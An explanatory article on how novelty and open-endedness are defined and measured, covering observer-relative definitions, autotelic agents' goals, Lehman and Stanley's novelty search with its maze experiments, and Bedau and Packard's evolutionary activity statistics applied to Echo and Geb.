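# Measuring novelty in open-ended systems, and whether a goal can be new without an observer

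## Goals, novelty and observers

An open-ended system keeps producing new things instead of settling into a final state or a loop. The usual example is biological evolution, which has produced new species for billions of years. Human technology is another. Researchers have been trying to build open-ended software since the 1990s. Early programs produced simulated organisms, and some later ones also produce goals. For instance, a simulated robot picks something to try, learns to do it, and picks again.

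People who build open-ended systems want to know whether the output is still new, which is hard to determine when the output is a goal. Goals have no physical properties to measure. A goal may also be new to a robot but familiar to its engineer, or differ from an earlier goal only in wording. Researchers have proposed several measures of novelty, but they disagree about how far any measure can be independent of an observer.

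### Artifacts and observers

An artifact is anything a system produces that someone can judge new or old, such as an organism, a text, a goal, or a policy (the rule a trained agent uses to choose its next action). *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) uses this broad sense of the word to define open-endedness as surprise that an observer can learn from.

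The observer is whoever or whatever judges novelty. It may be a person, a research community, an algorithm or the system itself, as when a robot keeps a list of its past goals and discards repeats. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) defines open-endedness relative to an observer: an observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which the process generates something new by that observer's standards. Such a process must produce new artifacts without limit. If the observer has counted N distinct artifacts by time t, there must be at least N + 1 by some later time, and the same reasoning applies again from there. A process that can produce only finitely many distinct artifacts is therefore not open-ended, however large that number is. The count depends on the observer, because one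 observer may consider an artifact new when another considers it too similar to an earlier one.

Two such observers differ in their models, meaning the categories, expectations and predictions with which each meets the next artifact. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with three observers of the same aircraft designs, all produced by one system. A mouse might find every design new but could not grasp the principles behind any of them. A student of aerospace engineering would find the designs new and learn from them, while a superintelligent alien who already knew the subject might find nothing new.

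### Goals and the agents that set them

In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) borrow their notion of a goal from psychology, where it means a mental representation of a future outcome that an organism is committed to reaching or avoiding. For machines, they define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description of the outcome and R is a goal-achievement function that measures how close the agent has come to it.

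If the goal is to move a red block to a point 10 cm along a table, 20 cm across it and 5 cm up, then z is the triple (10, 20, 5), and R can be the rule that the goal is reached when the block is less than 1 cm from that point. A block at (10.3, 20.4, 5) is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 cm away and meets the goal, while one at (12, 20, 5) is 2 cm away and does not. A goal in words, such as "put the cylinder in the drawer", needs a test with a yes-or-no result. Some goals cannot be checked from a single snapshot of the world. Whether an agent has jumped twice depends on what happened earlier, so the test needs either a memory or a description of the present that includes some of the past.

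The goal space is the set of goals that a representation can express and a generator can produce. If the representation is three coordinates and the generator picks any point within the gripper's reach, the goal space contains infinitely many target positions but no goals about noise. According to Colas and colleagues, engineers fix most goal spaces in advance, even very large ones. In one project, the goals were logical formulas built from relations such as being near something, holding it or seeing it. Agents that learn their goal space from experience still tend to pick goals between ones they have already met. Colas and colleagues name one exception, an algorithm called IMAGINE, which recombines parts of familiar sentences into goals outside the agent's experience.

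An agent is autotelic (from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, end) when it generates and pursues its own goals. Sigaud and colleagues point out that such an agent need not be open-ended, because it may keep drawing on the same short list of goals forever. Its choice of goals can also be constrained. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), Nachkov and colleagues describe a language-model agent that writes its own tasks. They concede that the implementation and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) always limit what the agent comes up with, even when the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

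### Five meanings of "new"

Calling an artifact new can mean at least five things. In each sense, the observer checks the artifact against a comparison set, using a criterion of sameness to decide whether it repeats anything in the set.

| "New" as in | Comparison set | What makes it "the same" |
|---|---|---|
| different from the past | artifacts the observer remembers | it is close enough to one of them |
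| rare | all the cases in some tally | it belongs to a common category in the tally |
| unpredicted | what a predictor expected at this point | it fits the prediction |
| interesting | what the observer already has or knows | it differs only in ways the observer does not care about |
| impossible before | everything the old rules allowed | the old rules could have produced it |

Measuring novelty as difference from the past requires a memory and a threshold. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) count an observation as novel when no stored item is "close enough" to it, which leaves the choice of memory and threshold open. They draw on the psychologist D. E. Berlyne, who distinguished things never encountered before from things not encountered for a few days or minutes, and unfamiliar features from familiar features in an unfamiliar arrangement. The memory can also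 be one person's or everybody's. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) reviews the work of the creativity theorist Margaret Boden, who distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history.

An event can be rare without being new. You may think a striking event you have experienced once is very unlikely to happen again, but you would recognise it at once if it did. Rarity also depends on how one groups the cases. In a lottery, the draw 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 is exactly as likely as 5, 11, 19, 26, 34, 41, yet only the first astonishes people. Günther Palm, in a book that Barto and colleagues discuss, explains this by how simply the draws can be described. Each of the N possible draws has probability 1/N. Only two, the first six numbers and the last six, are that simple to describe, so together they have probability 2/N, while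 nearly all the other draws have no simple description.

Calling something "unpredicted" also requires a predictor. In one of his musical parodies, Peter Schickele quotes a famous theme from a Beethoven symphony but replaces Beethoven's continuation with a banal one, and audiences burst out laughing. Beethoven's continuation is very rare in Western music; the researcher David Huron puts its probability below 0.007. Yet listeners expected it and were surprised by the commonplace one. A memory of past music or a tally of endings can't explain the laughter without the expectation that the theme had set up.

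Researchers do not all use "novelty" in the same sense, though. *Novelty is not surprise*, a 2021 study of human decision-making, also ties surprise to a learned model of the world, but it measures novelty by how rarely a state has occurred, which is close to a usage Barto and colleagues had called misleading.

Researchers require novelty to be "interesting" in order to exclude trivial cases. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) describe a simple model by Arend Hintze that endlessly generates new entities that are statistically much alike. They want to exclude such output, but admit that "interesting" is vague and subjective. They cite one attempt to make the term precise, a study of patents in which a new cluster of technologies counted as interesting if a pattern-finding algorithm identified it as statistically significant. This criterion is definite,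 but it still depends on someone's choice of algorithm. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) doubt that context can be removed entirely, since bicycle gears are an innovation only if the world has hills and riders care about getting up them.

"Impossible before" has an unusual comparison set, because it includes artifacts that nobody ever made. In what Boden calls transformational creativity, someone changes the rules that define a space of ideas and so reaches ideas that the old rules excluded. Wolfgang Banzhaf made a related distinction at a 2015 workshop in York, which Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016) summarise in *Open-Ended Evolution*. He held that one must define novelty relative to a particular model of the system, and he distinguished novelty within the model, novelty that changes the model, and novelty that changes the metamodel, which describes the kinds of things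 a model may contain. In chess, a position that no game has ever reached would be novelty within the model, while a new way for the knight to move would change the model. Adding hidden cards would change the metamodel, because chess has no place for that kind of thing. According to *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), Banzhaf and his co-authors treat novelty within the model as normal for any system that changes at all, and call a system open-ended only if it continually produces changes of model and metamodel.

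Even here, someone has to choose the baseline. If observers update the metamodel each time, the first joining of single cells into larger bodies counts as a transformation, but a later one may not. Soros and colleagues report that Tim Taylor has therefore proposed measuring novelty against the model and metamodel that applied when the system started. For goals, Sigaud and colleagues distinguish first-order problems, where every goal comes from one goal space, from second-order problems, where new goal spaces also keep appearing.

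### From artificial life to machine learning

Sigaud and colleagues trace the use of "open-ended" to describe intelligent machines to a 1969 paper. Sustained work on open-endedness began in the 1990s in artificial life, a field that studies living things by building lifelike processes in software, hardware or chemistry. Kristian Lindgren wrote of "open-ended evolution" in 1991, and Thomas Ray, whose program Tierra was a world of evolving computer code, used the phrase a few years later. They and others hoped for a continual stream of new organisms. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced activity statistics, which measure how far the parts of an evolving system persist because selection favours them. Alastair Channon's simulated world Geb passed the most demanding version of the test based on these statistics. But Stanley and colleagues recall that people who watched such worlds saw creatures learn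 to chase each other or grow faster, and not much else.

As definitions of open-ended evolution multiplied, some required endless novelty and others required rising complexity. In 2015 Emily Dolson, Anya Vostinar and Charles Ofria instead tried to list what open-ended evolution is not. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search, an algorithm that favours candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, had already separated the idea from simulated worlds. By 2019 Packard and colleagues were writing about "open-endedness in any form", arguing that a process need not be Darwinian to be creative. Machine-learning researchers now use the term in much the same way. *Hyperagents* (2026) defines it as the ability to continually invent "new, interesting, and increasingly complex artifacts", which combines three of the older requirements.

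Researchers differ over where open-endedness lies, and some place it in the environment. PowerPlay (2013) invents problems to challenge a learner, and POET (2019) generates increasingly hard environments together with their solutions. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) follows this usage, calling reinforcement learning (learning from reward) open-ended when the agent has no predefined final objective and must adapt to whatever situation arises in the domain.

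A second tradition places open-endedness in the agent. Around 2000 Juyang Weng and co-workers proposed robots that would keep developing under an internal programme and learn tasks their programmers had not known about. Research on curiosity and self-set goals took up similar aims. A recent example, *Is this machine playing?* (2026), examines whether a language-model agent sets tasks, experiments or plays without being asked to. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) covers both agents and environments. It calls an environment open-ended if improving in it keeps requiring new information at a rate that does not fall towards zero, and shows that unbounded rewards or an infinite choice of actions are not enough. The difference between agent and environment matters for measurement, because someone has to judge the environments in POET but the goals of an autotelic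 agent.

### A robot with six goals

Suppose a robot arm stands at a table with a handful of coloured blocks and a microphone. It is autotelic, and in the course of a day it sets itself these goals, in this order:

1. put the red block on the blue one;
2. put the blue block under the red one;
3. stack three blocks;
4. stack four blocks;
5. drop a block more loudly than before;
6. leave the blocks as another robot left them yesterday.

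The wording of the goals does not show which of them are new. One would also want to know what test goes with each sentence, what the robot remembers, and which goals its representation could already express in the morning.

Sigaud and colleagues discuss two cases that resemble items on the list. In one, an agent sets itself the goal of counting to N, for ever larger N. In the other, it aims for ever higher speeds that approach its maximum. Both cases meet the researchers' definition of an open-ended problem for an observer who accepts each step as new, but the researchers call such an observer naive. Whether it is also naive to call a stack of four new after a stack of three depends on what stacking four blocks requires that stacking three does not. Someone who saw the table yesterday may disagree with someone who did not about whether the last goal is new. The engineer who installed the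 microphone may find nothing new in the loud drop that startles everyone else in the room.

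## Novelty as distance from what has been tried

Difference from the past is the easiest of the five senses of "new" to turn into a program. Novelty search calculates how far a new artifact is from the artifacts in its memory. Lehman and Stanley introduced the method in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) and tested it at length in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011).

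Novelty search belongs to evolutionary computation, in which a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the best ones with small random changes (mutations), discards the worst and repeats. The program normally ranks candidates by fitness, a number that measures how close each one has come to an objective. Fitness can be misleading, which Lehman and Stanley illustrate with a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart. To get free you must first push them together, which looks like the opposite of progress, so a search that rewards progress will tend to reject that move. Novelty search ignores fitness and rewards candidates only for being different, in the hope that some of them are stepping stones to the objective.

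### How the score works

The algorithm runs each candidate and records what it did as a list of numbers. The designer decides which features go on the list, and this choice is the behaviour characterization. For a robot in a maze, it might be the two coordinates of the point where the robot stops. The algorithm then compares the candidate with the rest of the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were highly novel when they appeared. The candidate's score, its sparseness, is the mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

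ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour of candidate x, μ₂ is the second nearest, and so on. The designer chooses k by experiment, and Lehman and Stanley used 15. The highest-scoring candidates reproduce, and any candidate whose score exceeds a threshold, ρmin, enters the archive.

Suppose k is 2, the archive holds the three end points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and there is no other population. A robot that stops at (0, 9) is 8 from (0, 1) and 9 from (0, 0), so it scores 8.5. A robot that stops at (3, 4) is √18 ≈ 4.24 from (0, 1) and √20 ≈ 4.47 from (1, 0), so it scores about 4.36. With a threshold of 6, only the first robot's end point enters the archive.

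Now suppose the designer had recorded only the first coordinate. The archive then contains 0, 1 and 0. The first robot, at 0, matches two entries exactly and scores 0. The second, at 3, is 2 from its nearest entry and 3 from the next, so it scores 2.5. The ranking has reversed, although both robots behaved the same way as before.

Sparseness also differs from novelty in the everyday sense of happening for the first time, because it measures how crowded a region is. Once (0, 9) is in the archive, another robot that stops at the same point has neighbours at distances 0 and 8, so it scores 4, almost as much as the 4.36 for (3, 4), where no robot has ever stopped. An exact repeat scores 0 only when k neighbours share its end point.

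How to measure distance is also a choice. Lehman and Stanley squared it in their maze experiments. Squaring doesn't change the order of the two robots in the example, but it can in other cases. A candidate with neighbours at distances 5 and 5 scores higher than one with neighbours at 1 and 8 on average distance (5 against 4.5), but lower on average squared distance (25 against 32.5). Straight-line distance may also be the wrong measure in a maze, where two points on either side of a thin wall can be a long drive apart.

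The novelty threshold for entering the archive, ρmin, can also change during a run. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) describes a rule that raises ρmin by a fixed fraction when too many candidates enter the archive within a set number of evaluations, and lowers it when too few do. Because the threshold drops as novelty becomes scarce, an archive that keeps growing under this rule is weak evidence that the system keeps producing new things.

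### The maze experiments

In Lehman and Stanley's main test, a simulated robot has to drive through a maze in a fixed time. Six sensors measure the distance to obstacles, and four show roughly where the exit is. A small neural network steers the robot, and a program called NEAT evolves the network, starting with few connections and adding more over the generations. The test uses two mazes, both with dead ends that lead close to the exit. In the harder one, the robot must first go a long way in what looks like the wrong direction.

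Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of selecting robots. Fitness search rewarded robots for stopping close to the exit, while novelty search rewarded them for stopping far from where other robots had stopped. A control gave every robot a random score. The first two used the same information, the robot's final position, and all three used the same NEAT settings. Each run allowed up to 250,000 evaluations, where one evaluation is one robot's attempt at the maze. A robot that finished within five units of the exit counted as a solution. They later removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could drive out into empty space. The table gives the number of runs that found a solution.

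| Selection by | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| fitness | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| random score | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, while fitness search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, novelty search took 35,109 evaluations in its successful runs. Fitness search did no better than random selection on that maze, because its robots collected in the dead ends near the exit. Novelty search gives low scores to robots that end up in a crowded dead end, so the population spreads out and some robot eventually reaches the exit.

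Removing two walls eliminated almost all of this advantage, and the difference between 5 and 2 successes in 100 runs is not statistically significant. A robot could now get a high score by driving out of the maze at a slightly different angle from its predecessors, without learning anything about walls. The score was correct by its own definition, because the space outside was sparsely visited, but it could not exclude trivial novelty.

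The enclosed maze has a milder form of the same problem. Lehman and Stanley point out that the search could continue long after a robot had found the exit, producing robots that stop in slightly different places. A human observer would be unimpressed by these robots, even though each would count as new.

Another experiment used a two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Novelty search characterized each robot's behaviour by the position of its centre of mass at one-second intervals. Falling over in a new way could score as highly as walking, but the ways to fall are limited, and once they had been tried, a robot had to stay upright to do anything different. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for fitness search. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 for the best from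 fitness search.

These results are old. The networks that solved the hard maze had about 33 connections, and they are not a guide to training a robot today. The results are still useful here because Lehman and Stanley later changed what counted as a new behaviour while keeping the maze the same.

### Changing what the search records

A longer description of each attempt could give novelty search too many possibilities to explore, since there are far more possible routes than end points. To test this, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position up to 200 times per attempt, producing up to 400 numbers. Novelty search still solved the hard maze, with no significant loss of performance.

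They also made the description much cruder by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that ended in the same square as identical. They tried 24 grids, from 2 × 2 squares up to a resolution close to that of the original coordinates, with 40 runs each. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations and had to restart. The search was slowest on the 4 × 4 grid, where it took 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as the original version. That grid distinguishes only 16 behaviours, so under the definition of open-endedness by Sigaud and colleagues no process could be open-ended for an observer who used it, but the search still found the exit.

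Lehman and Stanley also tried limiting the archive to 250 entries, with each new entry replacing the oldest. All 40 runs solved the hard maze, in an average of 38,324 evaluations. Under this limit, an end point could count as new again after its entry was replaced. Having no archive seems to be worse. Salehi et al. (2021) review attempts to compare candidates only with the current population, and conclude that searches with an archive explore more and cover the space more evenly.

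Novelty search did much worse after another change, in which Lehman and Stanley recorded only the robot's distance from the exit, the quantity that fitness measures. It then solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. That was still better than fitness search, for which the paper reports four successes in one place and three in another. A coarse grid merges end points that are close together, but distance from the exit merges all the points on a circle, including points in different parts of the maze that robots reach by quite different routes. If many robots have already visited a dead end on the circle, the first robot to reach a promising place on the other side gets a low novelty score.

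Kistemaker and Whiteson isolated this effect in a simpler problem. Candidates started at (0, 0) on a 100 × 100 grid and had to reach (99, 99) by small random moves. In one version, each candidate consisted of four points, of which only the first mattered. When the characterization included all four points, 29 of 70 runs failed within two million evaluations. When it included only the first, the search needed 63,440 evaluations on average.

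They then folded the grid along the diagonal from the start to the target, so that (20, 70) and (70, 20) counted as the same behaviour. Both cells are 108 steps from the target, and by symmetry a candidate has the same prospects from either. The average fell to 27,427 evaluations. Folding along the other diagonal produced a behaviour space of the same size, but only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. That fold places the target corner on top of the starting corner, so a candidate that had crossed the grid looked the same as one that had never moved.

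To explain such results, Kistemaker and Whiteson define a candidate's descendant fitness probability, the chance that its descendants will have a given fitness after a given number of mutations. They argue that merging two behaviours helps when the characterization had treated them as very different but their descendants have similar chances of reaching a given fitness. On this account, the best way to judge whether two candidates are the same depends on what they might lead to.

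Their evidence from real mazes is more mixed. They compared recording only a robot's final position with recording eight positions along the way, over 70 runs in each of three mazes. In the hard maze the choice made no difference, perhaps because earlier positions there largely predict the last one. In the medium maze earlier positions predict the last one less well, and recording only the final position worked better, as they had expected. But in a star-shaped maze with narrow corridors, recording only the final position did substantially worse, even though the correlation between positions was only slightly higher than in the medium maze. They suspect that many robots got stuck in the corridors and finished at nearly the same point despite having very different potential, but they did not confirm this.

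Nobody can use descendant fitness probability to choose features in practice, either, because calculating it requires knowing the fitness of every possible candidate. Anyone who knew that would not need to search. Kistemaker and Whiteson call it ironic that a method designed to ignore fitness relies on prior knowledge so closely connected to fitness.

### Even coverage of a chosen space

*Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* (Stephane Doncieux and co-authors, 2019) presents a theoretical model of novelty search and checks it against one classic experiment. The paper asserts that in the long run the algorithm behaves like uniform random sampling of the behaviour space. This would be useful because the algorithm cannot sample behaviours directly. It can only mutate genotypes (the instructions from which it builds candidates), and the relationship between genotype and behaviour is complicated.

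But "uniform" has no meaning until someone has chosen the features. For example, robots might stop anywhere in a circular arena with a radius of 10 metres. If the designer records both coordinates, uniform sampling puts a quarter of the robots within 5 metres of the centre, since that inner circle has a quarter of the area. If the designer records only the distance from the centre, uniform sampling puts half of them there.

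Wiegand's *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* concludes that in simplified versions of novelty search, the archive converges to an ε-net, a set of points spread out so that every point in the space lies within a distance ε of one of them. On a line 10 units long, with k = 1 and a fixed threshold of 1, archived points must be more than 1 unit apart, so at most ten of them fit. Eventually no candidate can qualify as novel by this test. Wiegand describes the process as having two objectives, to cover the space and to pack the archive efficiently, even though the algorithm has no explicit objective.

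Selection continues after the behaviour space is full, because novelty scores are relative. Coverage is never perfectly even, so behaviours in less crowded regions still score higher. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, ran novelty search for 1,000 generations on a toy problem, on the hard maze and on a simulated arm that pushes a ball. Long after the population had reached the limits of each behaviour space, the search still favoured candidates whose mutated offspring spread widely across it. The same formula rewards behaviours unlike any before them early in a run and behaviours that have merely been rare later on.

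### The designer's part

Novelty search has no explicit observer who judges which robots are new, and anyone who has the archive and the formula will calculate the same scores. But the designer decides beforehand what the system remembers, how it categorises behaviour and when two behaviours count as the same. By choosing the features, the designer therefore acts as an observer. *Agent Spaces* (2021) criticises "the subjectivity of the behavior function" on these grounds, arguing that the exploration and diversity that novelty search achieves depend on the practitioner's beliefs.

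Lehman and Stanley would accept much of this. They write that the novelty measure, like a fitness function, must fit the domain and capture the differences in behaviour one hopes to detect. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues show how badly a plausible feature can fail. If the designer records a maze robot's final orientation instead of its position, a robot that spins on the spot can produce every possible behaviour without exploring the maze. The robot arm with the microphone has the opposite problem if its designer records only where the blocks end up, because a loud drop and a quiet one that leave the blocks in the same place then count as the same behaviour.

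The choice of features matters, although novelty search still worked with 400 numbers and with a 4 × 4 grid. All of those descriptions preserved the layout of the maze, so robots that ended far apart usually still looked different. The search therefore tolerates too little or too much detail, but some sets of features ruin it, as the badly folded grid shows. But the designer's choice of features does not determine everything. With the same features, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs before two walls were removed and in 5 of 100 afterwards.

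Some researchers responded by bringing a person back into the search. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls characterizing behaviours the most challenging aspect of novelty search. As its title indicates, it combines the algorithm with interactive evolution, in which a human user chooses the candidates that reproduce and is therefore an explicit observer.

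### Learning the features

The more common reply is that a program can find the features itself. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014), an early step in this direction, replaces features picked by hand for each task with features derived by a general procedure. The search explored the behaviour space most evenly when all of these features had equal weight, and it concentrated on the regions with the highest fitness when some had more weight than others. However, the researchers judged evenness on a map that used the derived features, which gives an advantage to a search based on the same features.

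Other researchers learn the features from data. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) criticizes hand-designed spaces for requiring prior knowledge of both the system and the task. A common method is to train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each observation into a few numbers and reconstruct the observation from them as accurately as possible. After training, these numbers serve as the behaviour characterization, and sparseness is calculated as before.

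The training data and the training objective now determine the features, instead of the designer. Suppose a camera photographs the table of blocks and the autoencoder can keep only one number per picture. In half the pictures a blinking lamp is on, which changes 400 pixels. In half of them, independently, a block is on the left instead of the right, which changes 20 pixels by the same amount. Encoding the lamp's state removes twenty times as much error as encoding the block's position, so the number will describe the lamp. The novelty score will then treat a change of lighting as a new behaviour and ignore the block.

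The data also limit what the measure can recognise later. If every training picture shows the blocks on the table, the network has not learned to describe a block on the floor, and it may give that picture nearly the same numbers as a familiar one. The score is therefore least reliable for the least familiar cases, which are the ones a novelty measure is meant to find. Training the network on what the search has found so far would help, but the early results would then influence which later differences the network can detect. Each round of training also changes the old distances, so an earlier behaviour may become more or less novel even if no new robot has run.

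Salehi et al. go further and drop both the archive and the comparison with nearest neighbours. They use a network to represent each behaviour as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and estimate novelty from that. The direction of the search therefore depends on the embedding, where distances need not match those in the original behaviour space. A behaviour space built by a person or a program has to suit the tasks the robot might face, as Doncieux and colleagues point out, and somebody still has to decide what those tasks are.

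Later systems have kept the archive and the feature space more often than the pure search for novelty. MAP-Elites, for instance, divides the feature space into cells and stores the best candidate found in each, which brings back fitness as a way to choose among similar candidates. Two features with five divisions each give 25 cells, but ten features give 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, so a later variant lets the designer fix the number of cells in advance. Some recent systems take their features from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, and this moves the choice of categories to whoever assembled that data.

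## Novelty as persistence under selection

Novelty search requires someone to decide in advance which differences in behaviour matter. In 1992 Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed waiting to see what lasts instead. Evolving populations constantly produce mutants, most of which die out within a few generations. If a new gene persists for thousands of generations, it has probably done something useful for the organisms that carry it. Bedau and Packard's activity statistics count these surviving genes, so nobody has to describe what any organism does.

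### Counting survivors

The statistics need a list of components, the units whose survival one wants to follow. These can be genes, whole genotypes, species or larger groups. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, attach a counter to each component and add one for every time step in which the component exists. The counter has no effect on the system. Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, states explicitly that a component has zero activity while it is absent, which gives this definition:

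aᵢ(t) = the number of time steps up to t in which component i has existed, if i exists at t; otherwise 0

Four statistics follow from the counters. Diversity is the number of components present:

D(t) = the number of components with aᵢ(t) > 0

Total cumulative activity adds up all the counters, and mean cumulative activity divides that total by the diversity:

A_cum(t) = Σ aᵢ(t)

Ā_cum(t) = A_cum(t) / D(t)

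New activity includes only the components whose counters lie in a band between a lower bound L and an upper bound U:

A_new(t) = (1/D(t)) · Σ aᵢ(t), over components with L ≤ aᵢ(t) ≤ U

The lower bound should exclude components that have survived by luck, and the upper bound should exclude those that established themselves long ago.

Suppose a run has four steps. Component X exists at all four, Y from step 2 onward, and Z only at step 3. The band covers 1.5 to 2.5, so it includes only components with an activity of exactly 2.

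| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| activity of X | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| activity of Y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| activity of Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| diversity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| total activity | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| mean activity | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| new activity | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |

X enters the band at step 2 and contributes 2/2 = 1. Y enters at step 3 and contributes 2/3. Z never reaches the band but still affects the results. Without it, the mean at step 3 would be 2.5 and the new activity would be 1. If Z reappeared at step 5, its counter would resume at 2 and Z would count as newly significant, although it had never lasted two steps in a row. Channon guards against this by ignoring a component that is missing from the previous record.

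### The neutral shadow

Some lineages last a long time by luck, so the lower bound needs a baseline. Bedau and his co-authors get one from a neutral shadow, a copy of the system with selection switched off. They tested the idea on Echo, a program by John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate according to strings of letters that serve as their genes. When an agent is born in Echo, a randomly chosen member of the shadow population reproduces, and when an agent dies, a randomly chosen shadow member dies. The mutation rate is the same in both populations. Members of the shadow population don't eat, move or interact, so none of their genotypes can outlast another by being better adapted.

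Bedau and colleagues next compare how often each activity value occurs in the two runs. Suppose the value 1 occurs 30 times in the real run and 60 in the shadow, 2 occurs 20 times in each, and 3 occurs 15 times in the real run and 5 in the shadow. The two distributions cross at 2, and they place a narrow band around that point. The band extends on each side by 5% of the distance from the crossing to the highest activity in either run. In one setting of Echo it ran from 170,000 to 250,000, and in another from 6,400 to 6,800. The crossing point is a lenient standard, since an activity of that size is as likely to come from the shadow as from the real run. But they also subtract the shadow's new and mean activity from Echo's, and count only what is left.

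No one can rerun the history of life without selection, so for fossils, Bedau and his co-authors assume that any group of organisms that left a trace must have been reasonably well adapted. Badly adapted groups, they reason, would probably have died out before leaving fossils. This filter is much less demanding than the one applied to the Echo data.

### Classes of long-term behaviour

Bedau and colleagues used the long-term trends in these statistics to sort systems into three classes, and Channon later divided the third according to what keeps growing. Total activity is diversity multiplied by mean activity, so it grows without limit if either of them does.

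| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | all of Echo's shadows; Echo when mutation is almost absent or almost certain |
| 2: bounded | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo with moderate mutation and frequent interaction |
| 3a: unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded | families in the fossil record |
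| 3b: unbounded | bounded | positive | unbounded | Geb |
| 3c: unbounded | unbounded | positive | unbounded | – |

The class numbering varies between papers. Standish's *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* gives a later version with four classes and puts the living world in class 4. The added class is for systems that keep the same components forever and produce nothing new.

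Bedau and his co-authors chose Echo because it looked especially promising, but its diversity stayed bounded across the whole range of mutation rates, interaction rates and metabolic costs in which agents could survive. With almost no mutation, a single genotype filled the world. When mutation was almost certain, nearly every child had its own genotype, and none lasted long enough to show whether it was any good. Standish reports that Tierra and his own model, Ecolab, also failed to reach the top class. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues had already found, in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (1997), that cumulative activity tended to rise in the biosphere but not in two artificial systems.

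The fossil result came from two data sets, one covering 7,111 families from all kingdoms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals. Diversity rose in both despite mass extinctions. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because recent rocks have yielded more fossils than old ones. Standish suggests that geography explains another part. On a single landmass, the number of species grows roughly as the area to the power 0.3. If a supercontinent breaks into six equal pieces, each piece should support about (1/6)^0.3 = 0.58 times the original number. If the pieces then share no species, the total is 6 × 0.58, or about 3.5 times the original. He calls this a rough calculation, but it gives a reason to doubt that all the growth in diversity came from a feature of evolution that artificial worlds lack.

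"Unbounded" also has a stricter meaning here than usual. A statistic counts as unbounded only if its highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, does not approach zero as time goes to infinity. If diversity grows as the square root of time, it reaches 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million. It will eventually pass any limit, but the ratio falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and continues towards zero, so diversity counts as bounded. Likewise, new activity counts as positive only if its average over time does not approach zero. A system that produced equal bursts of novelty at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would fail this test, although it would satisfy the definition by Sigaud and colleagues, which requires only that something new always comes later. Every run is finite, so any classification requires extrapolation.

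### Geb passes the test

Channon reported that his program Geb was the first autonomous artificial system to reach class 3. Its world is a 20 × 20 grid with at most one agent per square. A neural network controls each agent and takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. The agents can turn, move forward, kill the agent in front of them or mate with it. No fitness function ranks them, so an agent's genes spread only through its encounters with other agents.

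Channon calls the choice of components the biggest decision in applying the test. He rejected whole genotypes because they change length and contain much material that doesn't affect the agent. He then tried the genetic rules that build an agent's network. Many of these differed only in parts that had no effect, so a harmless mutation could replace a long-lived rule with a "new" one and restart the count. He finally ignored the parts most prone to harmless mutation and treated rules that matched in the remaining parts as one component. He also knew before the experiment that diversity would be bounded, because he had limited the size of both the networks and the population, so only class 3b was still possible.

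The run he describes lasted six million time steps and included more than 580 million reproductions. The standard method put the crossing point at about 142,000, but activities of that size were common in the shadow by the end of the run, so he used a band from 280,000 to 320,000 instead. In the last million steps, fewer than 3.5% of the shadow's activities were above the lower bound, while about 27% of Geb's were above the upper one. Geb's mean activity rose much faster than the shadow's, and its new activity stayed positive. Of 20 runs, 17 behaved this way. In two others the population almost died out, and in the third a mutation apparently stopped the only surviving species from reproducing.

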